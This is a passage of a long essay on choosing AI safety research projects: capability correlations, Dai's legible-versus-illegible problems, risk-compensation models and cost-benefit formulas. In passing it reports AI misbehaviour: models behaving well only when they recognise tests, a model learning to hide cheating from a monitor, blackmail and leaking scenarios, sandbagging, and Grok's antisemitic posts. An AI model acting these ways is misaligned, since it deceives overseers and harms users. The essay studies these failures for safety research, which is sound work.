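A companion essay, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), argues from these results that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that have a low or negative correlation with capability. They can leave other properties to capabilities researchers, whose work will improve them anyway. This version of the neglectedness rule doesn't require guessing what companies will find profitable, which Delaney and colleagues found hard to do for model organisms.

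Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the safetywashing study, and Thomas Woodside had earlier advised safety researchers to limit capability externalities, the speed-up of general AI progress that safety research causes as a side effect. They recommended measuring how each method affects general capabilities and preferring work that barely affects them. They did not want methods that make models worse, since developers would be less likely to use those. Their ideal project therefore has an alignment tax close to zero, which at least some companies have been willing to accept.

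Anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs, illustrates differential progress. Image models that classify ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. But if this trend held up to perfect classification, the detection score would reach only about 88%, where random guessing scores 50%. Going higher requires a method that improves detection more than the trend predicts.

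The essay's rule and the advice on externalities can conflict because they concern opposite directions of influence. The correlations describe how safety scores change as models become more capable, while an externality is the effect of safety research on capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended research on machine ethics partly because they expected few externalities. They may be right even though ETHICS scores have an 82.2% correlation with capabilities. Models learn more about morals as their general knowledge grows, but teaching them about morals probably won't improve their mathematics.

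Both measures differ from commercial value. Resistance to jailbreaks was negatively correlated with capability, so the rule favours working on it, but companies with public chatbots also have good reasons to fund it. A researcher who chose topics by the correlations alone could still end up in a crowded field.

### What the correlations leave open

Suppose companies discovered a complete defence against jailbreaks and applied it to all their large models but not to their small ones. Jailbreak resistance would then correlate closely with capability, and the test would look like one companies could use for safetywashing. A commenter on the essay, shash42, raised this problem. More capable models usually came out later and so benefited from more safety research, which could produce a correlation by itself. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and may not hold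 for later models.

The essay describes the ideal as training that makes as many safety properties as possible correlate with capability. AE Studio hopes negative alignment taxes will do much the same. If either approach succeeded, safety and capability would be highly correlated because safety research had worked.

The study also can't show what RLHF achieved for any particular model. Developers had already given all 26 chat models some training in following instructions, so the correlations reflect the differences that remained among them. To find out whether a method works, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues know this but doubt that people will keep to such comparisons. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted data used scores that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

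GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions intended for experiments on how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores have a 77.7% correlation with capability, and concluded that much of the research on supervision amounts to improving capabilities under another name. But the score measures only how many questions a model answers correctly, whereas an experiment on supervision would measure how much a method helps a non-expert judge the answers. The correlation is therefore a good reason not to use GPQA scores as evidence of safety, though it is a weak reason to abandon research on supervision.

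Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test matters either. A test that graded models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation can also be harmless. If every model scored between 90.0% and 90.5%, the scores could rank the models exactly by capability, but the differences would be too small to advertise, and a safety method that added five points would stand out.

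### Methods that improve both

Suppose that one extra point of capability usually comes with b extra points on a safety test. If a method raises capability by Δc and safety by Δs, its differential progress is Δs − bΔc. With b = 3, a method that adds 10 points of safety and 1 point of capability makes 7 points of differential progress, while a method that adds 1 point of safety and no capability makes 1. A researcher who wants differential progress should choose the first method, although a strict rule against capability externalities would exclude it because it also raises capability.

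In an online discussion, a critic of that rule used almost the same numbers and called for estimates of the trade-off. The critic guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects entirely, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. Another discussion included a similar estimate, that the harm from side effects is about 1% of the value of safety work. Avoiding 30% of safety topics to prevent that harm would lose far more value than the harm it prevented.

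Defenders of the rule accept that the balance between safety and capability is what matters, but argue that researchers will misjudge that balance because money and competition give them reasons to overrate the safety value of profitable work. The average effect may also be misleading, since Habryka's estimates for RLHF suggest that a single project can speed up AI far more than most. The rule is therefore more useful to a researcher whose method could enable a new product than to one who studies sandbagging.

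### Newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the study. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on the safety of AI agents and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. One of the safety tests, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and pick out the unsafe ones. Its usual score had a correlation of 76% with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 16%. The usual score also has a serious flaw, because a model that called every record unsafe would get 0.69, beating five of the 21 real models.

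Wang and colleagues also gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail somebody or leak information. Models with more knowledge were less likely to avoid doing so (a correlation of −44%) but did better at retail customer-service tasks (60%). After adjusting for knowledge, the researchers found no link between success at the customer-service tasks and any of three agent-safety scores. Buyers who chose the agent that served customers best would therefore have no clear assurance of getting a safer one. However, the sample was so small that the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 62% or more.

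Users' preferences are no better a guide to safety in *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. Models' safety on this test had a correlation of only about 10% with their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 frontier models in 10 languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, better general knowledge was correlated with fewer successful attacks (−47%), but the correlation shrank to −3% after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. The original correlation reflected broad differences between models and between languages, which may have many causes besides general capability.

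Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −64% between two safety scores among seven models, but it was 2% among 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. The 2024 study had 26 models, which is better but still a small sample. If they were a random sample, the 62.1% for Chatbot Arena would be compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%. The results for ETHICS and weapons knowledge are strong enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

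Like the older study, the newer ones found that some safety scores correlate with capability, while much dangerous behaviour does not decrease as capability increases. None of them covers the leading models of late 2026, and the pattern may change. adamk and colleagues observed that TruthfulQA scores had correlated less closely with capability among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy scores might also come to correlate more closely as models improve.

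The correlations could also rise without models becoming safer. If more capable models recognise tests more often and behave well during them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, safety scores will rise with capability even if behaviour outside tests stays the same. Researchers who relied on the correlations would then leave the problem to the companies when the tests no longer measured it.

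## How solving visible problems can bring deployment forward

Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, thinks extra work on a crowded problem may do harm, whereas defenders of the neglectedness rule usually treat it as redundant at worst. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI system, or allow its deployment, while the problem was unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well go ahead without a solution. Dai grants that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two.

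### Dai's argument

1. Leaders hold back a powerful AI system while problems that they recognise remain open.
2. Solving those problems removes their reason to wait, so they deploy the system sooner.
3. Leaders don't wait for problems that they don't recognise, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those.
4. Work on recognised problems therefore has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

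Suppose a company could finish a dangerously capable system by 2030. Its leaders know the system could help terrorists build biological weapons, and they won't release it until that problem is fixed, which will take until 2034. They don't see that the system could also gradually manipulate its users. A small outside group will solve that problem by 2033, and the company will use the solution because it has no downside. In 2034 the company releases the system with both problems solved. Now suppose a researcher helps with the biological weapons fix, and it is ready in 2031. The company releases the system that year, two years before anyone knows how to prevent the manipulation.

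If she instead convinces the leaders that manipulation is a serious danger, they will wait for both solutions, however long that takes. This is why Dai thinks making an obscure problem recognisable is almost as good as solving it. He would even prioritise it over working on the solution, because companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem their leaders don't understand. The neglectedness rule has the same weakness, since it directs researchers to problems whose solutions may never be used.

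In the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one commenter thought Dai had merely applied the familiar idea of replaceability, and quoted a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris imagines a laboratory that is close to building transformative AI and is handling alignment as sensibly as it can, and asks how technical research done now could improve its plan. He therefore steers away from work the laboratory will do anyway, as he would if he followed Dai's argument. But the two arguments lead to different conclusions about a researcher whom nobody could replace. If the biological work could not have been finished by 2031 without her, her contribution is more valuable under replaceability but more harmful under Dai's argument, because the company would otherwise have waited.

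Solving a problem early can bring deployment forward only if that problem is holding up the release. If the company also had to wait until 2034 for a defence against hacking, finishing the biological work early would not bring the release forward.

Dai adds that work on an obscure problem can turn from helpful to harmful when leaders start to recognise that problem while others remain obscure. He advises researchers to be ready to change direction when that happens. He also criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has turned to public outreach, for concentrating on the danger that misaligned AI takes over. He argues that after a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though other serious problems remained.

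### Problems that leaders may miss

Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, because he expected most readers to dismiss any example as unreal. He found legible problems easy to name. Most AI companies wouldn't release a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says that it wants to cause human extinction. He suggested that the most legible problem for Elon Musk's xAI is probably "wokeness".

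After many requests, Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). Much of it is philosophy, such as decision theory and the foundations of ethics. Other items concern how people and AI affect each other. For example, AI could give some people enough power to corrupt them, or manipulate people without anyone intending it. Under the heading "morality is scary", he argues that human morality often comes from competition for status, which amplifies random parts of what people value, with frightening results. He also worries that very capable AI systems will coordinate so well that resources and power become concentrated.

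An AI that does exactly what its developer wants could still cause several of these problems. A company could therefore solve alignment in this narrow sense, see no remaining obstacle, and release a system that makes the problems worse.

A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* doubted that the obscure problems deserve many researchers, arguing that the longer a problem goes without a clear explanation of how it would lead to a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. The commenter found some of the problems compelling but already legible. Others, such as the possibility of influencing universes far larger than our own, seemed too esoteric to matter before somebody has built an aligned AI.

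That objection is fair for the most abstract items but weaker for manipulation and the concentration of power, because it is easy to describe how either could end badly. But leaders can probably learn to recognise a danger that is easy to describe. Dai accepts that some of the problems on his list have become more legible over time, and any example that convinces a sceptical reader is likely to be one of these. It is therefore hard to name a problem that is both clearly important and certain to stay unrecognised.

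People could also leave the philosophy until after AGI, provided that the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. But a commenter who favoured this plan admitted that public pressure could lead the people correcting it to replace right answers with wrong ones. Dai also thinks that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy to help safely with alignment research, and that few people recognise this.

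### Whether the obscure problems become obvious

Many researchers who work on current models expect the hidden problems to become obvious. As one commenter described this view, ChatGPT and reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions have already made the dangers more apparent to everyone, and better systems will make them more apparent still. If so, having a solution ready when people notice a problem matters more than persuading them that it exists.

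A related reply is that problems become easier to solve as they become more visible. When researchers can demonstrate a failure in a model organism, they can test possible fixes, which they can't do with a failure that exists only in theory. The commenter who made it thought the best time for safety work is probably just before AI becomes dangerously capable, and that dropping a problem then because leaders had recognised it could be a serious mistake. Dai had compared problems "all else being equal", including how easy they are to solve, but in practice the more visible problems tend to be easier.

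Both replies work best for failures that researchers can produce in a laboratory, such as hidden goals. They work less well for a gradual concentration of power, which may become obvious only after it is hard to reverse.

Working on a recognised problem doesn't always bring deployment closer. One commenter suggested that jailbreak research could strengthen the case for a cautious policy if attacks consistently beat the defences. Research on sandbagging could have either effect. If a test shows that a model is hiding its abilities, leaders have a new reason to delay deployment, but convincing evidence that it isn't hiding them removes a reason for delay. By Dai's reasoning, that evidence is harmful if other dangers remain unrecognised, even if the test is accurate.

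Researchers may also need to solve recognised problems before they can solve less recognised ones. Dai anticipated this reply and attributed it to Christiano, who defended early RLHF by arguing that researchers needed a basic solution before they could tackle harder problems. Dai would question how much the harder work depends on the easier work. He would also ask Christiano whether some problems are even less legible than supervising very capable AI, and therefore safer and more valuable to work on.

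### Fixes that make hidden problems worse

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He worries that researchers often solve visible problems with methods that make hidden ones worse, and worries little that progress on visible problems will give people unfounded confidence. His main example of such a method is RLHF. Something similar happened in OpenAI's monitoring experiment, where penalties for writing about cheating taught a model to hide it.

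Wentworth distrusted Dai's version because it has the form "if we improve something, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". The usual answer to such arguments is that good things are good. He thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. The reply was that even a dangerous system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, so the case against capabilities research also depends on other people's bad decisions.

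That reply shows that an argument can depend on other people's mistakes and still be sound, but it doesn't show that leaders would make this particular mistake. Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on leaders making it, because a fix that makes deception harder to detect does damage whether or not it changes the release date. A researcher can often check for that damage by experiment, and can avoid it by choosing a different method for the same problem. Changing methods wouldn't avoid the harm in Dai's argument, because a perfect fix would bring the release forward at least as much as a flawed one.

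### Whether leaders wait for solutions

Another commenter called Dai's first premise "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because alignment problems were plainly unsolved and nobody powerful was moving to stop AI development. The commenter's example was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced antisemitic posts and called itself MechaHitler about a week before the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI.

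According to Killswitch's *Maybe We Shouldn't Let MechaHitler*, the contract was worth up to $200 million, and the government signed similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. So the award looks like part of a wider programme, and officials may have chosen xAI before the posts appeared. Still, they didn't withdraw after a failure that everyone could see and understand.

Another commenter observed that software companies have rushed releases since they stopped selling programs on CDs, because they can fix faults after users find them. Dai replied that his argument could be restated in terms of safety problems that are actually likely to delay deployment, and that work on those would still have low or negative value.

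This answer makes the logic hold by narrowing the claim. If everyone recognises a problem but the system would be released anyway, work on that problem doesn't bring deployment forward. Dai arrived at his argument partly by asking himself why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because of weaknesses in its model spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse spec.

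If leaders release systems despite dangers they already acknowledge, the other half of Dai's advice also loses much of its value, because convincing them that manipulation is a serious danger would not delay deployment. It might still lead them to fund a solution, but then solving the problem matters about as much as explaining it.

A commenter on Dai's list made this objection in commercial terms, having lost faith that leaders can be made to understand something when it isn't profitable for them. Someone answered that the heads of the AI companies don't want to lose control of AI, since they would die too, and would gladly accept a finished solution. The first commenter replied that investors would press a leader who slowed down to go faster, and that the leader might lose the job or the market. Dai was unsure how much of the conflict comes from mistakes that better arguments could correct.

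Some experimental evidence suggests that whether developers wait depends on competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the effect than its size. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

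Mistakes about whether companies will wait to release their models can do harm. One reader, who had spent time the previous month on protection against AI-assisted biological and similar attacks, cared slightly less about that work after reading Dai's post. If companies would release their models anyway, giving up such work leaves people exposed to a real danger and gains no time for anything else.

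### A model of safety and performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled a related effect in a 2022 working paper. In their model, companies choose how much risk to accept in return for a more capable system, rather than just whether to wait or go ahead. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses the model to explain how the systems that companies deploy could be as risky as before even if everyone learned to make AI safer. The cause is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite this effect. In a competitive industry the effect can be stronger, because a company that takes more risk may overtake its rivals.

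*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the variables of a closely related model. Each company divides its resources, X, between safety, s, and performance, p. A parameter θ measures how much safety suffers as performance rises, so that 1% more performance costs about θ% of safety. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* gives a payoff formula, which for the first of two companies is:

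payoff = q × p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − (1 − q) × d₁ − r × X₁

Here q is the chance that neither company causes a disaster, which equals s₁/(1 + s₁) × s₂/(1 + s₂). The fraction p₁/(p₁ + p₂) is the first company's expected share of a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, the first company loses d₁ instead. The price of resources is r.

In a simple example, two identical companies compete, resources cost nothing and θ is 1, so s = A/p, where A is the quality of safety technology. Each company raises its performance until the extra share of the prize no longer justifies the extra risk. At that point, each company's chance of causing a disaster is 1 / (2(1 + 2d)). If a disaster costs a company twice the value of the whole prize, d is 2 and the chance is 10%. The chance that at least one company causes a disaster is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

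The quality of safety technology doesn't appear in that formula. Suppose A is 9 at first, which gives a performance of 1, and a breakthrough doubles it to 18. If both companies kept their performance at 1, the total risk would fall to about 10%. But each can gain on the other by building a more powerful system, so both double their performance. Neither wins a larger share, and the total risk returns to 19%.

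The result changes if companies reach a performance boundary, the level beyond which better performance is prohibitively expensive. The breakthrough then makes them safer, because they can't respond to it by taking more risk. The last column of the table adds Dai's concern, which is not part of the original model. It assumes an unrecognised danger that the companies ignore. The chance of disaster from this danger is 5% at a performance of 1 and rises in proportion to performance.

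| Situation | Performance | Total recognised risk | Total risk including the unrecognised danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 1 | 19% | 23% |
| After it, with no boundary | 2 | 19% | 27% |
| After it, with a boundary at 1.5 | 1.5 | 15% | 21% |
| After it, with a boundary at 1 | 1 | 10% | 15% |

With no boundary, the breakthrough raises the total risk from 23% to 27%, because the companies build more powerful systems without becoming safer in the ways they recognise. With either boundary, it lowers the total risk. The exact return to 19% depends on the simple formula for safety, and some changes to that formula would give a different figure. In the original model, cheaper safety can also raise risk without any unrecognised danger. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins, and Modeling Cooperation considers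 it highly unlikely in practice.

The model implies, oddly, that safety research is most useful when companies care little about safety. Such companies already operate at the performance boundary, so any improvement in safety reduces risk. Companies that hold back for safety can take more risks in response, so only very large improvements are certain to help. The model also leaves out safety research that leads to higher-performance technologies. Modeling Cooperation expects such research to cause some risk compensation even at the boundary, though probably less than for companies far below it. Work on a safety method with a negative alignment tax may well be research of this kind, because the method makes the product better as well as safer.

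*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold and share the risk of disaster. The firms race permanently when the risk is low but not when it is high. A safety advance that lowered the risk enough could therefore restart a race that the firms had stopped out of fear.

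This matters only if companies are holding back to begin with. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the EA Forum, called this condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it exists today. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they can't offset added safety by going faster, and safety work is simply good. The essay's author replied that the aim was to explain the logic, not to claim that it applies to any particular field.

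### What release decisions suggest

In 2023, Anthropic pledged in writing to hold back certain models until it had adequate safeguards, which is the kind of waiting the argument assumes. It has also waited in practice over dangers its leaders recognised, delaying Claude 3.7 Sonnet over biological weapons and Mythos for four months over hacking. The six-week training delay in November 2026 is weaker support, because Anthropic didn't tie it to any one problem whose solution would end the delay.

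OpenAI's handling of Astra first supports the premise, then contradicts it. The company paused training over the model's hacking abilities, but later released it without waiting for outside testers to determine whether it was safe.

Some leaders do hold back finished models for weeks or months, mostly over misuse. If they will wait about four months at most, solving the problem in advance can bring a release forward by only about that long. Dai's own list includes the idea that short pauses in AI development are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so losing this little time may not matter much.

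Solving visible problems could do much more harm under a law that banned the release of very powerful AI systems until their developers had solved a specified set of problems. Companies might then wait for years, and researchers could use the time to study dangers that the law had missed. Each solution to a listed problem would shorten that time, unless lawmakers kept adding newly recognised problems to the list.

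## Combining adoption and neglectedness in one estimate

A rough formula can combine a project's chance of adoption and its replaceability with its relevance to the danger and its side effects:

value = R × A × (1 − D) − H

R, for relevance, is how much the work would reduce the risk if companies used it. A is the chance they adopt it, and D is the chance somebody else would do the same work in time. H is the harm from speeding up AI progress. Nobody has measured A or D for real projects, so the numbers in these examples are invented and only show how the quantities interact.

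With R set to 1 and H to 0 for now, a project's value is A(1 − D). An improvement to RLHF that every company wants, and that several company teams are already working on, might have a 0.9 chance of adoption and a 0.9 chance that others do it anyway, so its value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A fix for sandbagging that slows the model down might have a 0.1 chance of each, so its value is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two projects are equally valuable, although the adoption rule favours the first and the neglectedness rule favours the second. Both are worse than a project with an even chance of each, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If profit raises A and D equally, so that both are x, the value is x(1 − x). This is highest at x = 0.5 and falls towards zero as x approaches 1, which the adoption rule favours, or 0, which the neglectedness rule favours.

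A researcher shouldn't necessarily look for moderately profitable projects, because multiplying A by 1 − D is correct only if the two chances are independent, and they aren't when both depend on profit. She might have chosen 0.5 for both because she can't tell whether companies will find the method profitable. If they do, both chances are 0.9, and if they don't, both are 0.1. The project is worth 0.09 in either case, so its expected value is 0.09, not 0.25. A project is much more valuable if she has some reason to think companies would adopt the method but wouldn't develop it themselves.

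### Profitable methods that nobody has found

A profitable method that everyone has overlooked might have a 0.9 chance of being adopted and only a 0.2 chance of being found by others in time. Its value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, eight times that of the RLHF project.

James Brady of Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, argues that researchers should look for such methods. He calls an investment an alignment windfall if a company expects it both to help align very powerful AI and to improve the company's finances within 3 to 12 months. He thinks companies choose the most profitable method they know of, which may not be the most profitable one that exists. Outsiders can therefore influence companies by changing which methods are profitable, for example through regulation, or by discovering and promoting methods that are already profitable.

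Brady's main example is Elicit's use of factored cognition. Elicit divides a job such as reviewing the scientific literature into small steps, has AI models do each step separately and combines the results. People can supervise these steps more easily than one long chain of hidden reasoning. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they also value accuracy. Brady hopes other companies will copy the approach out of self-interest. The example shows how a safety benefit can be part of what a company sells, but it is weaker evidence that markets overlook such methods, since a company was already selling this one.

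Brady gives two reasons why the market might have missed a profitable method. Start-ups work in short cycles and mostly improve what they already have, and a company that finds a windfall has an incentive to keep it secret. Academics have more freedom to explore, but they often lack the data and computing power. Short cycles are a good reason to expect a low D, though less so at the largest laboratories, which can fund research that takes years to produce results. Secrecy makes D harder to judge because it stops rivals from copying a method, but also means that a company may already have the method our researcher hopes to discover.

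AE Studio thinks the alignment field has missed ideas because its talent and funding are concentrated on a handful of agendas. It wants to try many neglected approaches that each have a small chance of being crucial, and once gave the example of 100 approaches with a 1% chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But approaches may share assumptions and fail together. If the 100 approaches formed ten independent groups that each succeeded or failed as a whole, the chance would be about 10%.

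The calculation also changes for a researcher who can try only one approach. The value of 0.72 applies only if she finds the method. If her search has a 1% chance of success, its expected value is 0.0072. The crowded RLHF project, with a 50% chance of success, is worth 0.045, about six times as much. The search is better only if its success would reduce the risk more than six times as much as success on the RLHF project. AE Studio might well believe that it would, since it doubts that RLHF aligns the underlying model at all.

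A reader proposed to AE Studio a new model design meant to encourage concern for others. The company worried that the design wouldn't compete with leading models, so methods specific to it wouldn't help with the most dangerous ones. But AE Studio's list of neglected approaches also included provably safe designs, and it saw their possibly high alignment tax as a reason to give them more attention and funding. Either judgment may be right, depending on whether researchers can lower the tax.

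Both Brady and AE Studio have a commercial interest in the argument. Brady considers his own company the best example of a windfall, and he ended his essay by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. AE Studio could benefit from the government funding that Rosenblatt has requested for neglected alignment research. These interests give both a reason to overestimate how many overlooked profitable methods remain. They don't refute the argument, though, because people who believed they had found such a method would probably start a business.

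### Unprofitable methods that a law requires

An unprofitable method can also score well if a law requires it. If companies would comply in 70% of cases, and there is a 10% chance that someone else will do the research in time, the project scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

That assumes the law exists. Suppose instead that it has a 20% chance of passing, and that the chance of adoption without it is 5%. The overall chance of adoption is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18, and the project is worth about 0.16, which is still more than either of the projects worth 0.09. Once companies expect the law to pass, however, they have a reason to fund the research themselves. If D rises to 0.6, the project is worth only 0.28 even when the law is certain. An outside researcher therefore contributes most by starting before the law looks likely, but that is also when her work is most likely to go unused.

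A method's cost may not be the best guide to whether a law will require it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who shares the researcher's concerns but is in a hurry. That developer adopts whichever measures reduce risk most for their cost, so a method is more likely to be adopted if it becomes less costly or more effective. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees adopts whatever satisfies them, so adoption depends partly on how easily outsiders can understand the method and check that the company is using it.

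A weaker method can therefore be worth more. With D at 0.1, if the best method has an R of 1 but only a 0.2 chance of becoming a legal requirement that companies follow, it is worth 0.18. A method 60% as effective, but with a 0.7 chance because inspectors can verify it, is worth 0.38. This is one reason Redwood Research has favoured control, which outsiders can evaluate more reliably than alignment.

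Governments could also make safety more profitable. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and rules that take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The research credit would lead companies to do more safety work, which would raise D and reduce what an outside researcher adds. Society would still be safer, but the formula doesn't capture that gain because it measures one person's contribution, not the total amount of safety.

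### When relevance or harm changes the ranking

If both methods are equally relevant and do no harm, the undiscovered profitable method scores 0.72 and the legally required one scores 0.63. The ranking reverses if the profitable method is less than 87.5% as relevant as the required one. Nobody can estimate relevance that precisely, so the two projects are effectively tied. The profitable method's lead over the sandbagging fix is much more secure, because that ranking would reverse only if the profitable method were less than 12.5% as relevant as the fix.

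Subtracting a fixed amount for harm is too simple. A method that nobody uses speeds up nothing, and if others would have developed it anyway, most of the acceleration would have happened without her. If h is the harm the method does when companies use it, a better formula is:

value = A × (1 − D) × (R − h)

The table applies this formula to the four projects. The two unprofitable projects have an R of 1 and zero harm in every column. The profitable projects have an R of 0.5 in the last three columns.

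| Project | Equal relevance, no harm | Profitable methods half as relevant | And h = 0.4 | And h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF improvement | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.009 | −0.009 |
| Undiscovered profitable method | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.072 | −0.072 |
| Sandbagging fix | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Method required by law | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When h reaches 0.4, the sandbagging fix becomes more valuable than the undiscovered method, even though companies are only one-ninth as likely to adopt it. When h exceeds R, the undiscovered method does eight times as much damage as the RLHF improvement, because nobody else was about to cause that damage. Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about h in the case of RLHF, and their estimates differed enough that one gives the work a positive value and the other a negative value.

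Commercially valuable methods also tend to speed up AI progress, because customers often pay for greater capability. A researcher who finds a method with a negative alignment tax should therefore expect h to be above zero. But a careful developer may respond to faster progress by spending more on safety, since extra capability matters less to a company that already has plenty. Redwood Research makes this argument but expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread to other companies.

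### Employees, academics and grant-makers

A method's value can depend on who works on it. An employee of an AI company can write the code that puts a safety method into use and argue for it in meetings. If that raises the chance of adoption from 0.1 to 0.5, the sandbagging fix is worth 0.45 to her and 0.09 to an outsider. *Ten people on the inside* imagines a company where only ten people work on misalignment, and suggests that they could substantially reduce the risk even on a minimal budget. They would need cheap methods, but not necessarily profitable ones.

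An employee contributes less if her colleagues would do the same work without her. One contributor to the discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* usually advises safety researchers not to leave companies that have very few of them, but makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to implement reasonable safety methods. If such colleagues raise D to 0.8, the fix that was worth 0.45 is worth only 0.10.

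An academic can't deploy safety measures in a company's models, but she can spend years on a question that no product team would fund. Her best projects probably need unusual expertise and little computing power, because a company with far more computing power is likely to overtake her on the others. She can raise the chance of adoption by making her work easy to transfer. *Ten people on the inside* recommends that outsiders plan "exportable research" for the few concerned people within a company. A method that works on open models and comes with usable code is easier to transfer than one that requires the company to rebuild its training process. Publishing a profitable discovery gives it to every developer at once, which increases both its adoption and how much it speeds up AI development.

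AE Studio's calculation applies more directly to funders than to individual researchers, because a grant-maker can fund 100 unlikely ideas and needs only a few to succeed. Rosenblatt wants programmes like those of DARPA, the American defence research agency, to test many such ideas quickly and share partial results. The projects should fail for unrelated reasons, or the grant-maker is in effect making one large bet. D also has to include other funders. If another foundation would have supported the same researcher, the grant mostly frees that foundation's money, and its value depends on what the foundation funds instead.

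Grant-makers can also fund work that raises A directly. If a finished method has a 0.1 chance of adoption, paying engineers to make it cheaper or experts to explain it to legislators may achieve more than funding another method that will probably go unused.

### When AI systems do the research

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* exempts AI systems that do alignment research from its warning about a 10% performance tax, because they don't compete for customers. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop, and automated alignment research for it would cost 1% of that, or $10 million, without the tax. A 1,000% performance tax would add $100 million, raising the cost of the research to $110 million, or 11% of the model's development cost.

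Leike thought a 10-fold or even 100-fold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. In this example, a 100-fold tax would make the research cost slightly more than the model. That cost would be easier to justify if the research found a solution that worked for all later models. Then the tax would matter only if it raised the total above what humanity could pay in time. Leike adds that if each new generation of models has a higher performance tax, the taxes compound. Delay also remains a problem, because alignment research that falls behind capabilities is of little use unless developers slow down.

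*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* extends the idea to commercial systems. If only 0.1% of an AI system's actions could lead to a catastrophe, making those actions 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by about 10%. But if developers have to treat 1% of actions this way to avoid missing the dangerous ones, the total cost nearly doubles. The plan depends on identifying dangerous actions in advance, which is hardest when a model is hiding its intentions.

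Recent experiments give a rough idea of the resources automated research requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable problems, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

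Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the computing used to train the models, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. A tax of 10 times the agents' cost would raise their total to about $1,400, and a tax of 100 times would raise it to about $13,000. A company could easily afford $1,400, and could probably afford $13,000 if the method worked on its real products.

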